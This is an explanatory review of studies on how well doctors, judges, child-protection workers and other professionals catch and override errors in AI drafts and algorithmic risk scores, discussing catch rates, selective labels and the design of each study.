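The percentages O'Kane and colleagues quote are shares of notes. Most of the fall in errors happened before the doctor saw the text. Transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. Doctors then cut the 41 that remained by about half, and the remaining errors of any kind by 29%. These figures are net of any new errors that transcriptionists or doctors introduced while editing.

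Doctors are not necessarily worse checkers than transcriptionists. The transcriptionists edited text for a living and saw it first, when it was still full of easy errors such as "cereal" for "serial". The doctors could catch only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed. A doctor who now reviews an AI draft has no transcriptionist to edit it first, so she has to find both the easy and the hard errors. She would probably catch more than half of them, but the study did not test this. The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is evidence for two rounds of review, one of them by a trained editor.

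The doctors also corrected some kinds of documents more thoroughly than others. They removed 59% of the remaining errors from office notes, but only 19% from surgical reports and 16% from discharge summaries.

Some doctors may hardly have read the notes they signed. When a recording was unintelligible, the transcriptionist left a blank between question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, which are obvious to anyone who reads the passage, and in three instances the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues take the marks as a sign that some clinicians do not review their notes thoroughly, if at all. But some doctors may have seen the blank and no longer remembered what they had said. Half of the notes were signed more than 23 hours after coming back to the doctor, and one was signed after 146 days.

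Other errors got past everyone because the text still looked normal. One doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note therefore read as an order for a dose every four hours, whether or not the patient was in pain.

Two of the researchers' auditors independently marked errors in a sample of 33 notes, and each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, although most of the disagreements concerned minor wording. An audit can count only the errors its auditors notice, so it overstates the doctors' catch rate if auditors and doctors tend to overlook the same errors.

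### Notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note, which the doctor then edits and approves. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe. The physicians rated 356 of their own drafts for errors and for the harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it.

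Of the rated drafts, 18% had omissions, 11.5% had invented information, and 9.3% had real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error that posed a serious risk. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error that posed a serious risk.

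The pilot cannot show how many of those errors reached the patient's record. The physician who checked the draft also decided whether it contained an error, so any error she overlooked is missing from the data, and every reviewer would appear to have a catch rate of 100%. An independent listener with the recording could have found the errors that the physicians missed. The ratings do provide a minimum for the base rate of errors, at least among these volunteers, which is useful to a hospital planning a proper audit.

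Taylor and colleagues also had editing figures from the scribe's vendor for 960 notes. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 143 notes (15%) unedited. They had found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the drafts they rated, so a perfect reviewer could have left far more than 15% unedited. But nobody knows whether the 143 unedited notes were free of errors.

Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average. Some of this variation is surely due to taste. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking heavily edited and unedited notes over time for early signs that doctors are becoming less vigilant. A drop in editing would be a good reason to look more closely, but it could equally mean that the scribe had improved.

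Looking at what doctors change gets a little further. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. They found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which they grouped into 713 edits. Most concerned clinical content: 40% of the edits touched on tests, procedures or orders, 30% on symptoms and 27% on medication. (One edit could involve several of these.)

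Some of the changes clearly corrected mistakes. One draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Other changes added detail to a statement that was already true, as when "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy". Both kinds count as edits to clinical facts. Guo and colleagues also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and did not check them against recordings of the visits. Their study therefore shows that doctors correct substantive errors in AI drafts, but it does not count the errors that doctors left in.

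A doctor may also reject a draft altogether. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week trial at Stanford Health Care in which 11 hospital doctors used an AI tool to draft the discharge summary's account of the patient's stay. AI text went into the final note in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). In some of the other 43%, doctors may have ignored accurate drafts because they preferred their own words or had already written the summary, so that share doesn't measure how often they overrode the AI.

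Randomised comparisons of AI scribes do not establish how well doctors catch errors either, since they usually measure time saved or stress. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a trial by Lukac and colleagues that compared two scribes with doctors' usual note-writing. Both scribes improved some measures of burnout but still produced clinically significant inaccuracies, and these results do not show how many of them the doctors caught.

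### Why omissions are hard to notice

The physicians at Davis reported omissions more often than any other error, as did physicians who tried a tool that summarises a patient's earlier notes. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten physicians in San Diego who tested the tool on real patient records before its launch. Across 147 summaries, the physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the source notes.

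Kahl and colleagues conclude that omissions are harder to detect than inventions and may be a larger threat. Their counts include only the omissions that the physicians noticed, so the real ratio of omissions to inventions could be even higher than 46 to five. The problem may have partly eased since then, because the tool used the original 2023 version of GPT-4 and could process only a few pages of notes at a time. Newer models can process much longer records, although they still have to select what to include.

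A doctor checking an AI-drafted note for omissions faces the same difficulty as a lawyer whose AI-written brief leaves out a controlling case. As O'Kane and colleagues put it, the reader has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is present. The doctor has to recall the consultation, or go back through the source, and ask whether each fact belongs in the note.

*CARE* (2026), which proposes software for detecting gaps in AI summaries, reports a small experiment in which three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents. The researchers had labels for the information that each summary had wrongly left out. Without the software, the clinicians marked 50.4% of these omissions (95% interval 41% to 60%). They spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review, so haste is unlikely to fully explain the misses. Their individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%, so the average is a poor predictor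 of how another clinician would do.

When the software flagged possible omissions, the figure rose to 79%, with almost no change in the time taken. The researchers counted an omission as covered if either the clinician marked it or the software flagged it, whether or not the clinician agreed with the flag. Clinicians marked only 52% of what the software flagged, so the share of omissions that would have made it into a corrected summary could be lower than 79%.

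Omissions also make the ground truth harder to establish. A summary has to leave things out, and Kahl and colleagues note that emergency doctors and primary care doctors want different things from it. Two careful auditors may agree that a drug dose is wrong but disagree about whether a note should have mentioned the patient's transport home. Not every omission is serious, either. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which AI notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented. Of the inventions, 44% could have caused major harm, compared with 17% of the omissions. An audit may understate how well review works if it counts every omission equally, and will greatly overstate it if it ignores omissions.

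### Would a doctor sign it?

In some studies, clinicians judge AI drafts without putting them to use. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a *JAMA Network Open* study of 1,294 discharge summaries from five London hospital sites, covering admissions between September 2022 and September 2023. Doctors wrote 649 of the summaries in the usual way, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the other 645. Practising physicians reviewed them retrospectively rather than while discharging patients.

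The physicians were 22.2 percentage points more likely to find an AI summary fit to sign with minor edits or none. They also rated each summary for the harm that missing or incorrect information could cause, and gave scores of 3 or more to 26.2% of the AI summaries and 45.1% of the doctors' summaries. For the section on follow-up plans and requested actions, they gave these scores to 26.8% of the AI summaries and 51.5% of the doctors' summaries.

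These results measure how clinicians rated the drafts and how willing they were to sign them. They don't measure how often clinicians caught errors. A physician who missed an error in an AI summary would have rated the summary higher than one who caught it, so poor reviewing would have raised the AI's score.

The study still helps show how much a low catch rate matters. If its ratings are right, a doctor who signed every AI draft unread would have sent out fewer potentially harmful summaries than doctors who wrote their own. Review would then be a way to improve an already better draft, and the errors it missed would have to be weighed against the errors doctors make when they write. But the comparison may not hold for difficult patients, since the median stay was only three days.

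The London finding that AI drafts were better than doctors' notes may not carry over to other hospitals either. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a similar comparison at a Dutch academic hospital, where eight clinicians assessed 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. Both clinicians reviewing a case trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%. The AI summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. The two hospitals used different systems and different questions, so the disagreement is not surprising.

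### Heart scans from an unknown reader

A doctor who reviews an AI draft usually knows that AI wrote it, so if she accepts it, she may be responding to its content or to her opinion of AI. In an older trial, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) separated the two by hiding from cardiologists whether a first reading came from a machine or a person, then comparing how they treated each kind.

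The readings measured ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Normally a sonographer, or heart ultrasound technician, traces the outline of the chamber on the video, and software calculates the percentage. A cardiologist then accepts or adjusts the tracing. Bryan He and colleagues randomly assigned 3,495 scans from a Los Angeles hospital to a first reading by AI or by a sonographer. Ten cardiologists saw the full scan with one tracing, in their usual reporting software, and gave a final reading.

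The trial was an overt workplace experiment in realistic conditions. The cardiologists had agreed to take part, and no patient was waiting for the result because the scans dated from 2019 and already had clinical reports. The blinding worked well. When the cardiologists were asked after each scan who had made the first reading, they guessed correctly for 32% of scans and wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest.

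| | AI first reading | Sonographer first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,740 | 1,755 |
| Cardiologist made any change | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Cardiologist changed the reading by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| The change crossed the 35% threshold | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Final reading was more than 5 points from the 2019 report | 50.1% | 54.5% |

The 35% threshold matters because doctors consider an implanted defibrillator for patients below it. Cardiologists changed the AI's readings less often than the others, without knowing which were the AI's. Since the researchers randomised the source of the first reading, the source must have caused this difference.

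But a change, like any override, isn't necessarily a caught error. A cardiologist who raises a first reading from 50% to 57% may have corrected it or made it worse, and the trial had no ground truth to determine which.

The closest thing to a correct answer for each scan was a cardiologist's report from 2019, but it cannot be treated as the truth. The final reading differed from that report by more than five points for about half the scans, whichever source had made the first reading (last row of the table). Cardiologists evidently disagree by this much about the same heart, so many of the changes in the trial may have been ordinary differences of opinion.

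Cardiologists may have changed the AI's readings less often because those readings were better or because their mistakes were harder to see. The evidence leans towards the first explanation. Final readings that began with the AI differed from the 2019 reports by an average of 6.3 points, compared with 7.2 points for those that began with a sonographer. If the cardiologists had accepted many bad AI readings, their final readings would probably have differed more from the 2019 reports. The comparison shows that using the AI did not make the final readings less consistent with earlier ones, but it doesn't show how many AI errors the cardiologists missed.

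The cardiologists' final readings also stayed close to the first reading they saw, whether it came from the AI or a sonographer. They differed from the AI's reading by an average of 2.8 points and from the sonographer's by 3.8, in each case about half as much as they differed from the 2019 report. He and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay near a starting figure. Because it happened with human readings too, some apparent deference to AI may be a response to seeing any reading already on the screen.

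### Screening trials and the final result

The largest trials of AI in medicine assess the whole process. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, researchers randomised women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. They could then compare how many cancers each method found, how many healthy women it called back, and how many cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds. A health service deciding whether to adopt AI needs these figures. In simulated studies, by contrast, researchers can give doctors wrong AI advice and count the errors they catch, but no patient's health depends on the outcome.

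As in other randomised rollouts, very different catch rates can produce the same result, because alert radiologists can make up for a worse AI. Suppose that 100 women in the AI group have cancer and the process finds 90 of the cancers. The AI may have marked all 90, with the radiologists agreeing each time and finding none of the ten it missed, which is a catch rate of zero for missed cancers. Or the AI may have marked only 70, and the radiologists may have found 20 of the other 30 themselves, a catch rate of 67%.

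The AI in MASAI also helped decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. Part of any benefit could therefore come from directing their attention to the riskiest images, even if they never corrected the AI.

In screening, researchers need time to establish who had cancer. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed may show up only when it causes symptoms or at the next screening round, which can be years later. Until then, the woman appears healthy and both readings appear correct.

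## Overruling algorithms in shops, courts and child protection

Some of the most informative field studies of people overruling algorithms come from shops, courts and child-protection agencies. The courts and agencies used statistical risk scores, which are far simpler than language models. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed usually comes to light eventually, but when an algorithm predicts what a person will do, the decision that follows can prevent anyone from finding out whether the prediction was right.

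### When the right answer stays hidden

A risk score is harder to check than a drug dose in a draft letter, which is right or wrong when the AI writes it. If a defendant with a 20% predicted chance of committing a new crime commits one, the prediction may still have been sound, since about one in five such defendants would be expected to. Showing that a score is bad requires the outcomes of many similar defendants.

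The judge's decision also affects whether anyone can tell if an override was right. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining a man before trial, but the judge releases him. If he returns to court without committing a crime, the override looks right. But if the judge jails a man the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody can tell whether he would have committed a crime if released.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge's decision | Does anyone learn how the defendant behaves when free? |
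|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Yes |
| Detain | Release | Yes |
| Release | Detain | No |
| Detain | Detain | No |

A court can count how many released defendants went on to offend, but it cannot observe how many detained defendants would not have offended if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment solves part of it, because researchers can then compare whole groups without knowing the right decision for each person.

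### Merchants and the power to override

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether a retailer of replacement car parts made money by letting its merchants overrule a data-driven tool. The tool helped decide which products to stop stocking, and merchants normally had the power to overrule it.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining products.

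This is probably because a tool that learns from past sales has little data on new products. A merchant may know that local garages have started asking for a part before the sales figures reflect it. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the figures probably reflect most of what the merchant knows, so an override is more likely to replace a good recommendation with a worse one.

The 5.77% combines good and bad overrides, so it is not a catch rate. This hardly matters to the retailer, which can keep overrides for growing products and restrict them for the rest.

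The result is a weaker argument for removing overrides altogether. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe two failures of unsupervised pricing algorithms. One led to a $23 million price for a textbook, and the other priced thousands of products at a penny, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone who saw these prices would have stopped them. Such failures are so rare that a field experiment may not include one, in which case its average effect would leave out the main benefit of letting a person intervene.

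### A judge with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw a risk score when deciding on bail. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls it the first randomised field trial of how such scores affect judges. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, rates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date and how likely he is to commit a new crime, each on a scale from one to six. It also gives a yes-or-no warning for violent crime. It uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or sex. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

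The recommendation was either cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge could accept, modify or ignore it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first paper on the trial, explains that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the score. Assignment lasted 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which reuses the trial's data.

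Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They could compute the algorithm's recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
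| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen the score and 75.5% when the judge had, so the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail was about 25% in both groups.

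The judge was usually more lenient than the algorithm. After seeing a recommendation of cash bail, the judge still chose a signature bond in 162 of 335 cases (48%).

#### Comparing decisions when half the outcomes are missing

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge demands cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble. The researchers cannot see or count mistakes of the first kind, but they can work out whether the score made them more or less common.

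Suppose that each group has 1,000 defendants, with these invented results:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 620 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 240 |

Because assignment was random, the number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge gave signature bonds to 20 more of these people in the second group, there must be 20 fewer of them among those who had to post cash bail. In symbols, let *R* be the share of defendants who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, and *B* the share who get cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond:

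*R*(with) + *B*(with) = *R*(without) + *B*(without)

The change in *B* is therefore the change in *R* with its sign reversed. In the example, the score prevents 20 unnecessary bail orders and ten crimes by people on signature bonds, although nobody knows how many unnecessary bail orders there were in total. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, a defendant behaved better because the judge told him about a high score.

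In the real data, the score made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes, whether the outcome was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. In cases where the recommendation was cash bail, the researchers also found no clear sign that seeing it made the judge better at choosing when to overrule it.

Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm never decided a case. Where the two agree, they make the same mistakes, so only the disagreements matter. If the judge gave a signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail, the outcome is known. But in 9.4% of the cases decided without the score, the judge demanded cash bail against a recommendation of a signature bond, and how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results that the algorithm could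 have had.

The range of possible results was narrow enough to show that following the algorithm every time would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed and, for violent crime, more mistakes overall. Whether the judge or the algorithm is preferable still depends on how someone weighs the two kinds of mistake. For violent crime, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as wrongly giving a signature bond. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge only if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad. The researchers also tried a large language model of the time in the judge's place, and it too did worse than the judge.

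The judge thus made better decisions than the algorithm, but apparently not by checking it, because the judge decided about as well without seeing its recommendations. A court that wanted better decisions still had reason to keep the judge.

#### The same score in Utah

A second trial of the Public Safety Assessment shows how much the override rate depends on who is reviewing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first-arrest cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The judges were harsher than the recommendations. They demanded cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they had not seen the score, and in 46.1% when they had.

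Overall, the judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 57.7% of cases without the score and 51.7% with it. This six-point difference is close to the one in Dane County, although the Utah judges overrode the recommendation about twice as often. Seeing the score may still have changed some of their decisions, so a high override rate does not show that reviewers ignore a tool.

The visible outcomes in Utah can also mislead. Among defendants who had to post cash bail against a recommendation of release, police arrested or cited about 14% for a new offence within two years. We don't know how many would have offended if the judge had followed the recommendation, so we can't tell from this figure whether the overrides were right.

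### A risk score for child-protection teams

Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge. Their own trial involved about 170 child-protection workers in a large Colorado county. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a team of about five workers has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. The county investigates about 30% of reports.

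The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation, so the workers always knew something important that was missing from the score.

Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned which families' scores teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children. Workers knew about the trial and could see when a score was unavailable, but they were making decisions about real cases. They did not have to consult the score, but according to their notes, they did so in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

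Grimon and Mills tracked what happened to the children using hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's judgement. They combined six measures, including injuries, emergency admissions and visits related to drugs or alcohol, into an index of harm. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Hospital admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (*p* = 0.068).

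The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The confidence interval for the index only just excludes zero, and the fall in injuries is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. However, all six measures improved. In a small group of cases, workers should have seen the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable. Children in those cases fared about the same as those in the comparison group.

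#### What workers did with a high score

The number of investigations stayed the same, and a child's score had almost no relation to whether workers investigated the case, with or without the tool. The result therefore did not come from workers investigating more of the children with high scores.

Seeing the score changed which children workers chose to investigate among those with similar scores. Children whom workers decided not to investigate came to 0.06 standard deviations less harm when the team had seen the score (*p* < 0.1). Since the agency had not investigated these children in either group, the difference suggests that workers got better at recognising who was safe.

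The contrast was greatest where workers chose not to investigate a child with the highest score, 20. Without the tool, such children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When workers had seen the score and still chose not to investigate, the figure was about 0.1. The difference is uncertain (*p* = 0.070), but it suggests that workers who disagreed with the score usually had a good reason.

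The workers' training gave examples of such reasons. A child from a family with a long history would get a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect as state law defines them. A child with no history would get a low score, but the law required an investigation if the report clearly alleged sexual abuse. The tool had calculated the score correctly in both cases. Counting every disagreement as a caught error would therefore overstate how many errors the workers caught, and counting every disagreement as a failure to follow the tool would also be wrong.

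When workers could see the score, notes from their meetings mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often, and words about timing and change, such as "new" or "prior", 4.3 points more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant in light of it. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But the researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to think about the family's past.

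#### Would the score have done better alone?

The researchers could not legally let the tool decide by itself, so they used the group without access to the tool to estimate what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. When the workers' decision matched what this rule would have required, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. When workers had investigated a child outside the top 30%, the researchers assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm. When workers had not investigated a child in the top 30%, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

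These assumptions favour the algorithm. Even so, workers who could see the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone across the range that Grimon and Mills consider realistic, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that workers using the score probably do better than the algorithm alone. The trial does not prove this, but it is a reasonable conclusion because the assumptions favoured the algorithm.

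### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

None of these trials isolated errors in the tool's own calculations, but an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how call workers at a child-protection hotline responded when a fault gave them wrong risk scores.

The county introduced its scoring tool in August 2016. Workers took the call, could look up the family's records, and saw a score from 1 to 20. This was the highest score of any child in the report. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or above, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. Workers could still decide against investigating if a supervisor approved.

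The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the score's inputs, so a family with several past contacts might have appeared to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. A smaller share of the mismatch came from case details that changed over time, for instance when workers identified a different suspected abuser.

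They could therefore define an error clearly, as a displayed score that differed from the one the model should have produced. This definition did not depend on what later happened to the child, so the selective labels problem did not arise. But it did not establish whether the child was in danger, because even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction.

The analysis covered 11,802 reports up to December 2017. It left out cases without a score, cases the law required workers to investigate, and families already under investigation, since workers had no decision to make about the last two groups.

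#### How often workers followed the wrong scores

| Cases | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers overrode the mandatory label in 34% of the cases that carried it, and in 43% of those where it was wrong. A supervisor had to approve each override, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

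Workers investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled families, and the 43% they did not investigate overstates how many wrong labels they caught. They also decided against investigating some correctly labelled families, for reasons such as a weak allegation or a recent investigation. They would have passed over some of the wrongly labelled families for the same reasons, without noticing anything odd about the score. The rate for correctly labelled families must be below the overall 34%, since that figure includes the wrongly labelled ones. The gap between the two rates is therefore more than nine percentage points, and it is better evidence than the 43% that workers could tell wrong labels from right ones.

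Scores that were too low produced a larger gap. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated those whose correct score was higher about twice as often as the others. After an investigation, the agency opened a case for more than half of these families, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. Workers seem to have recognised real need that the displayed score understated. (The agency's decision to open a case is known only for families that workers chose to investigate, so it says nothing about those they passed over.)

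Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated families with an inflated score about as often as families who had correctly received the same score. They may have been more afraid of missing an abused child than of sending an unnecessary investigator. Or the inflated scores may have been only slightly wrong. Replacing a family's past contacts with zeros would usually lower its score, so most of the large errors were probably underestimates.

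#### Did the workers notice the errors?

Workers who ignored the tool could have produced much of this pattern. A worker who reads the correct records and decides for herself will tend to agree with a score calculated from those records, even if the screen shows a different score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked whether the tool had changed anything. The overall share of reports that workers investigated stayed at about 45%, but for families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. They knew of no policy change at the time that could explain the rise, and they conclude that workers used the tool without following it blindly.

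But they also found that, after the tool arrived, workers investigated these high-risk families at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. If seeing a high score had caused the rise from 58% to 71%, the rate should not have risen for families with falsely low scores. There may have been too few of these families to reveal a difference. Or the tool may have led workers to study the records more carefully regardless of the score, much as the Colorado teams seem to have paid more attention to a family's circumstances.

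The workers also do not appear to have discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that workers might have spotted it if the tool had displayed the information behind each score. Without it, they could make a good decision about a family without realising that the score was wrong, so they would have had no reason to report a problem. A county could have relied partly on its workers to protect individual children, but it would have waited a long time for them to discover that the software was broken.

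#### Conditions that helped

These workers had unusually good conditions for catching errors. They heard the allegation themselves and could open the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who have only ever practised with a tool would do as well. A reviewer who sees only the AI's answer, or a summary written by the same faulty system, has a much harder task.

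Many of the errors were also small. Displayed scores were usually the same as the correct ones or very close, and a worker who sees a 13 instead of a 14 has almost no error to catch. Small errors make a tool safer, but they also mean that many of the study's 11,802 reports were not serious tests of the workers.

The fault was a natural experiment, and it probably did not affect all families alike. Families with long records had more information to lose, and the calls about them may also have described more serious allegations. Workers may have responded to what they heard on the phone rather than to the records. That would still be a good reason to overrule a low score, but it would not help a reviewer who has no independent source of information.

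### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Judges in Maryland also received incorrect recommendations, but people rather than software made the mistakes. The state's sentencing guidelines give judges a recommended sentence, which someone has to calculate for each case. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used errors in these calculations to study how much the recommendations influence judges.

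De-Arteaga and colleagues compare those results with their own from Allegheny County, where workers corrected low scores more reliably than high ones. The Maryland judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

The judges may not have noticed that the high recommendations were errors. A judge who thinks the guidelines are generally too harsh will go below a high recommendation whether or not it contains a calculation error. In signal detection terms, she has a low threshold for objecting to severity. The call workers may have had a similarly low threshold for objecting to a score that seemed to put a child at risk.

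Whether the errors are too high or too low can therefore change how good a reviewer looks. If every mistake had overstated the recommended sentence or the risk, the Maryland judges would have looked alert and the Allegheny workers much less so, but the workers would have looked like the better reviewers if every mistake had been too low.

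## Workplace experiments with faulty AI output

The errors that call workers in Allegheny County faced came from a database fault, and many were tiny. In an experiment, researchers can choose the errors, show them to hundreds of professionals and change one condition at a time. Researchers have done this in five experiments with recruiters, consultants, business researchers, teachers and managers. They varied whether people had an AI and how accurate it was, whether suspicious passages were highlighted, or who was labelled as having done the work.

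The drawback of this control is that nobody outside the experiments depended on the results, so no applicant missed an interview and no pupil got a wrong mark. In four of the five experiments, the professionals also knew they were in a study.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

A reviewer whose AI is nearly always right has little reason to check it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built an economic model in which a more accurate AI can reduce the reviewer's effort so much that the person and the AI together do worse. He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications.

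He hired the recruiters through a freelance platform at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The job advertisement presented the employer as an independent consultancy choosing candidates for a large organisation and did not mention an experiment. The recruiters therefore probably thought the job was real, which makes this study closer to a covert field experiment than the other four are.

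The applicants' details came from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills. The recruiters had to decide whom to interview for a software job based only on mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision against the applicant's test result.

He randomly gave recruiters no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" AI that reported the correct answer. The instructions told recruiters how accurate their AI was. Recruiters also learned whether they had decided correctly after each of the first 12 applications, so they could learn when to trust the AI. The results cover only the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

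| | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score from 1 to 10, taking confidence into account | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |

(The first three rows add each AI's estimated effect to the average without AI.)

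The evidence is weak for Dell'Acqua's conclusion that recruiters did better with the bad AI than with the good one. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). On the score that also counts confidence, the difference is borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters with the bad AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else, although they did not click on significantly more of its sections. Recruiters with the good AI took about as long as those with no AI. The difference may be better explained by the bad AI slowing people down than by the good AI making them less attentive. The extra time spent with the bad AI also shrank during the one-hour job, from 12.5 seconds per application in the first half of the main phase to 7.8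 in the second.

#### A rough catch rate

The paper gives no catch rate, since its accuracy figures cover all applications and not only those where the AI was wrong, but we can derive one from the averages. A recruiter decides correctly by either following a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. If we subtract the share of recommendations followed from the share of correct decisions, the right recommendations that recruiters followed cancel out. This leaves the share of all recommendations that were wrong and rejected, minus the share that were wrong and followed.

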